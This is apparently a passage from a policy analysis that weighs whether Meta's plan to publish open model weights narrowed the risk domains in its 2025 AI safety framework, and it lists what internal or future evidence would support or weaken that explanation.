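Comparisons with other companies do not suggest that openness explains the narrow scope either. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and still lists manipulation and AI research among its risks. The comparison is imperfect because Google keeps its most advanced Gemini models closed, and so has less to lose from a strict threshold. In early 2025, few Western developers besides Meta planned to publish their best models, so there is almost no closer comparison.

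The plan to publish weights probably reinforced Meta's focus on misuse and made marginal comparisons more attractive. Nothing in the public record shows that Meta would have chosen more risk domains without that plan. Meta's statement that it would keep releasing models openly is weak evidence of motive, because the company would have written it whether or not the plan influenced its choice of domains.

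Direct evidence would have to come from Meta's staff or internal documents. An early draft that included a third domain, with a comment that it could delay a Llama release, would strongly support the self-interested explanation. So would similar testimony from staff who took part in the decision. Minutes from the threat-modelling workshops could be evidence against it if they showed that experts had proposed loss of control and dropped it because nobody could design a simulation.

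Meta's future decisions could also provide indirect evidence. The hypothesis would look much stronger if Meta removed loss of control from the thresholds for open models but kept it for closed ones. If Meta withheld a model's weights because of poor results on loss of control, the hypothesis would look weaker, since Meta would have done what it supposedly wrote the 2025 framework to avoid.
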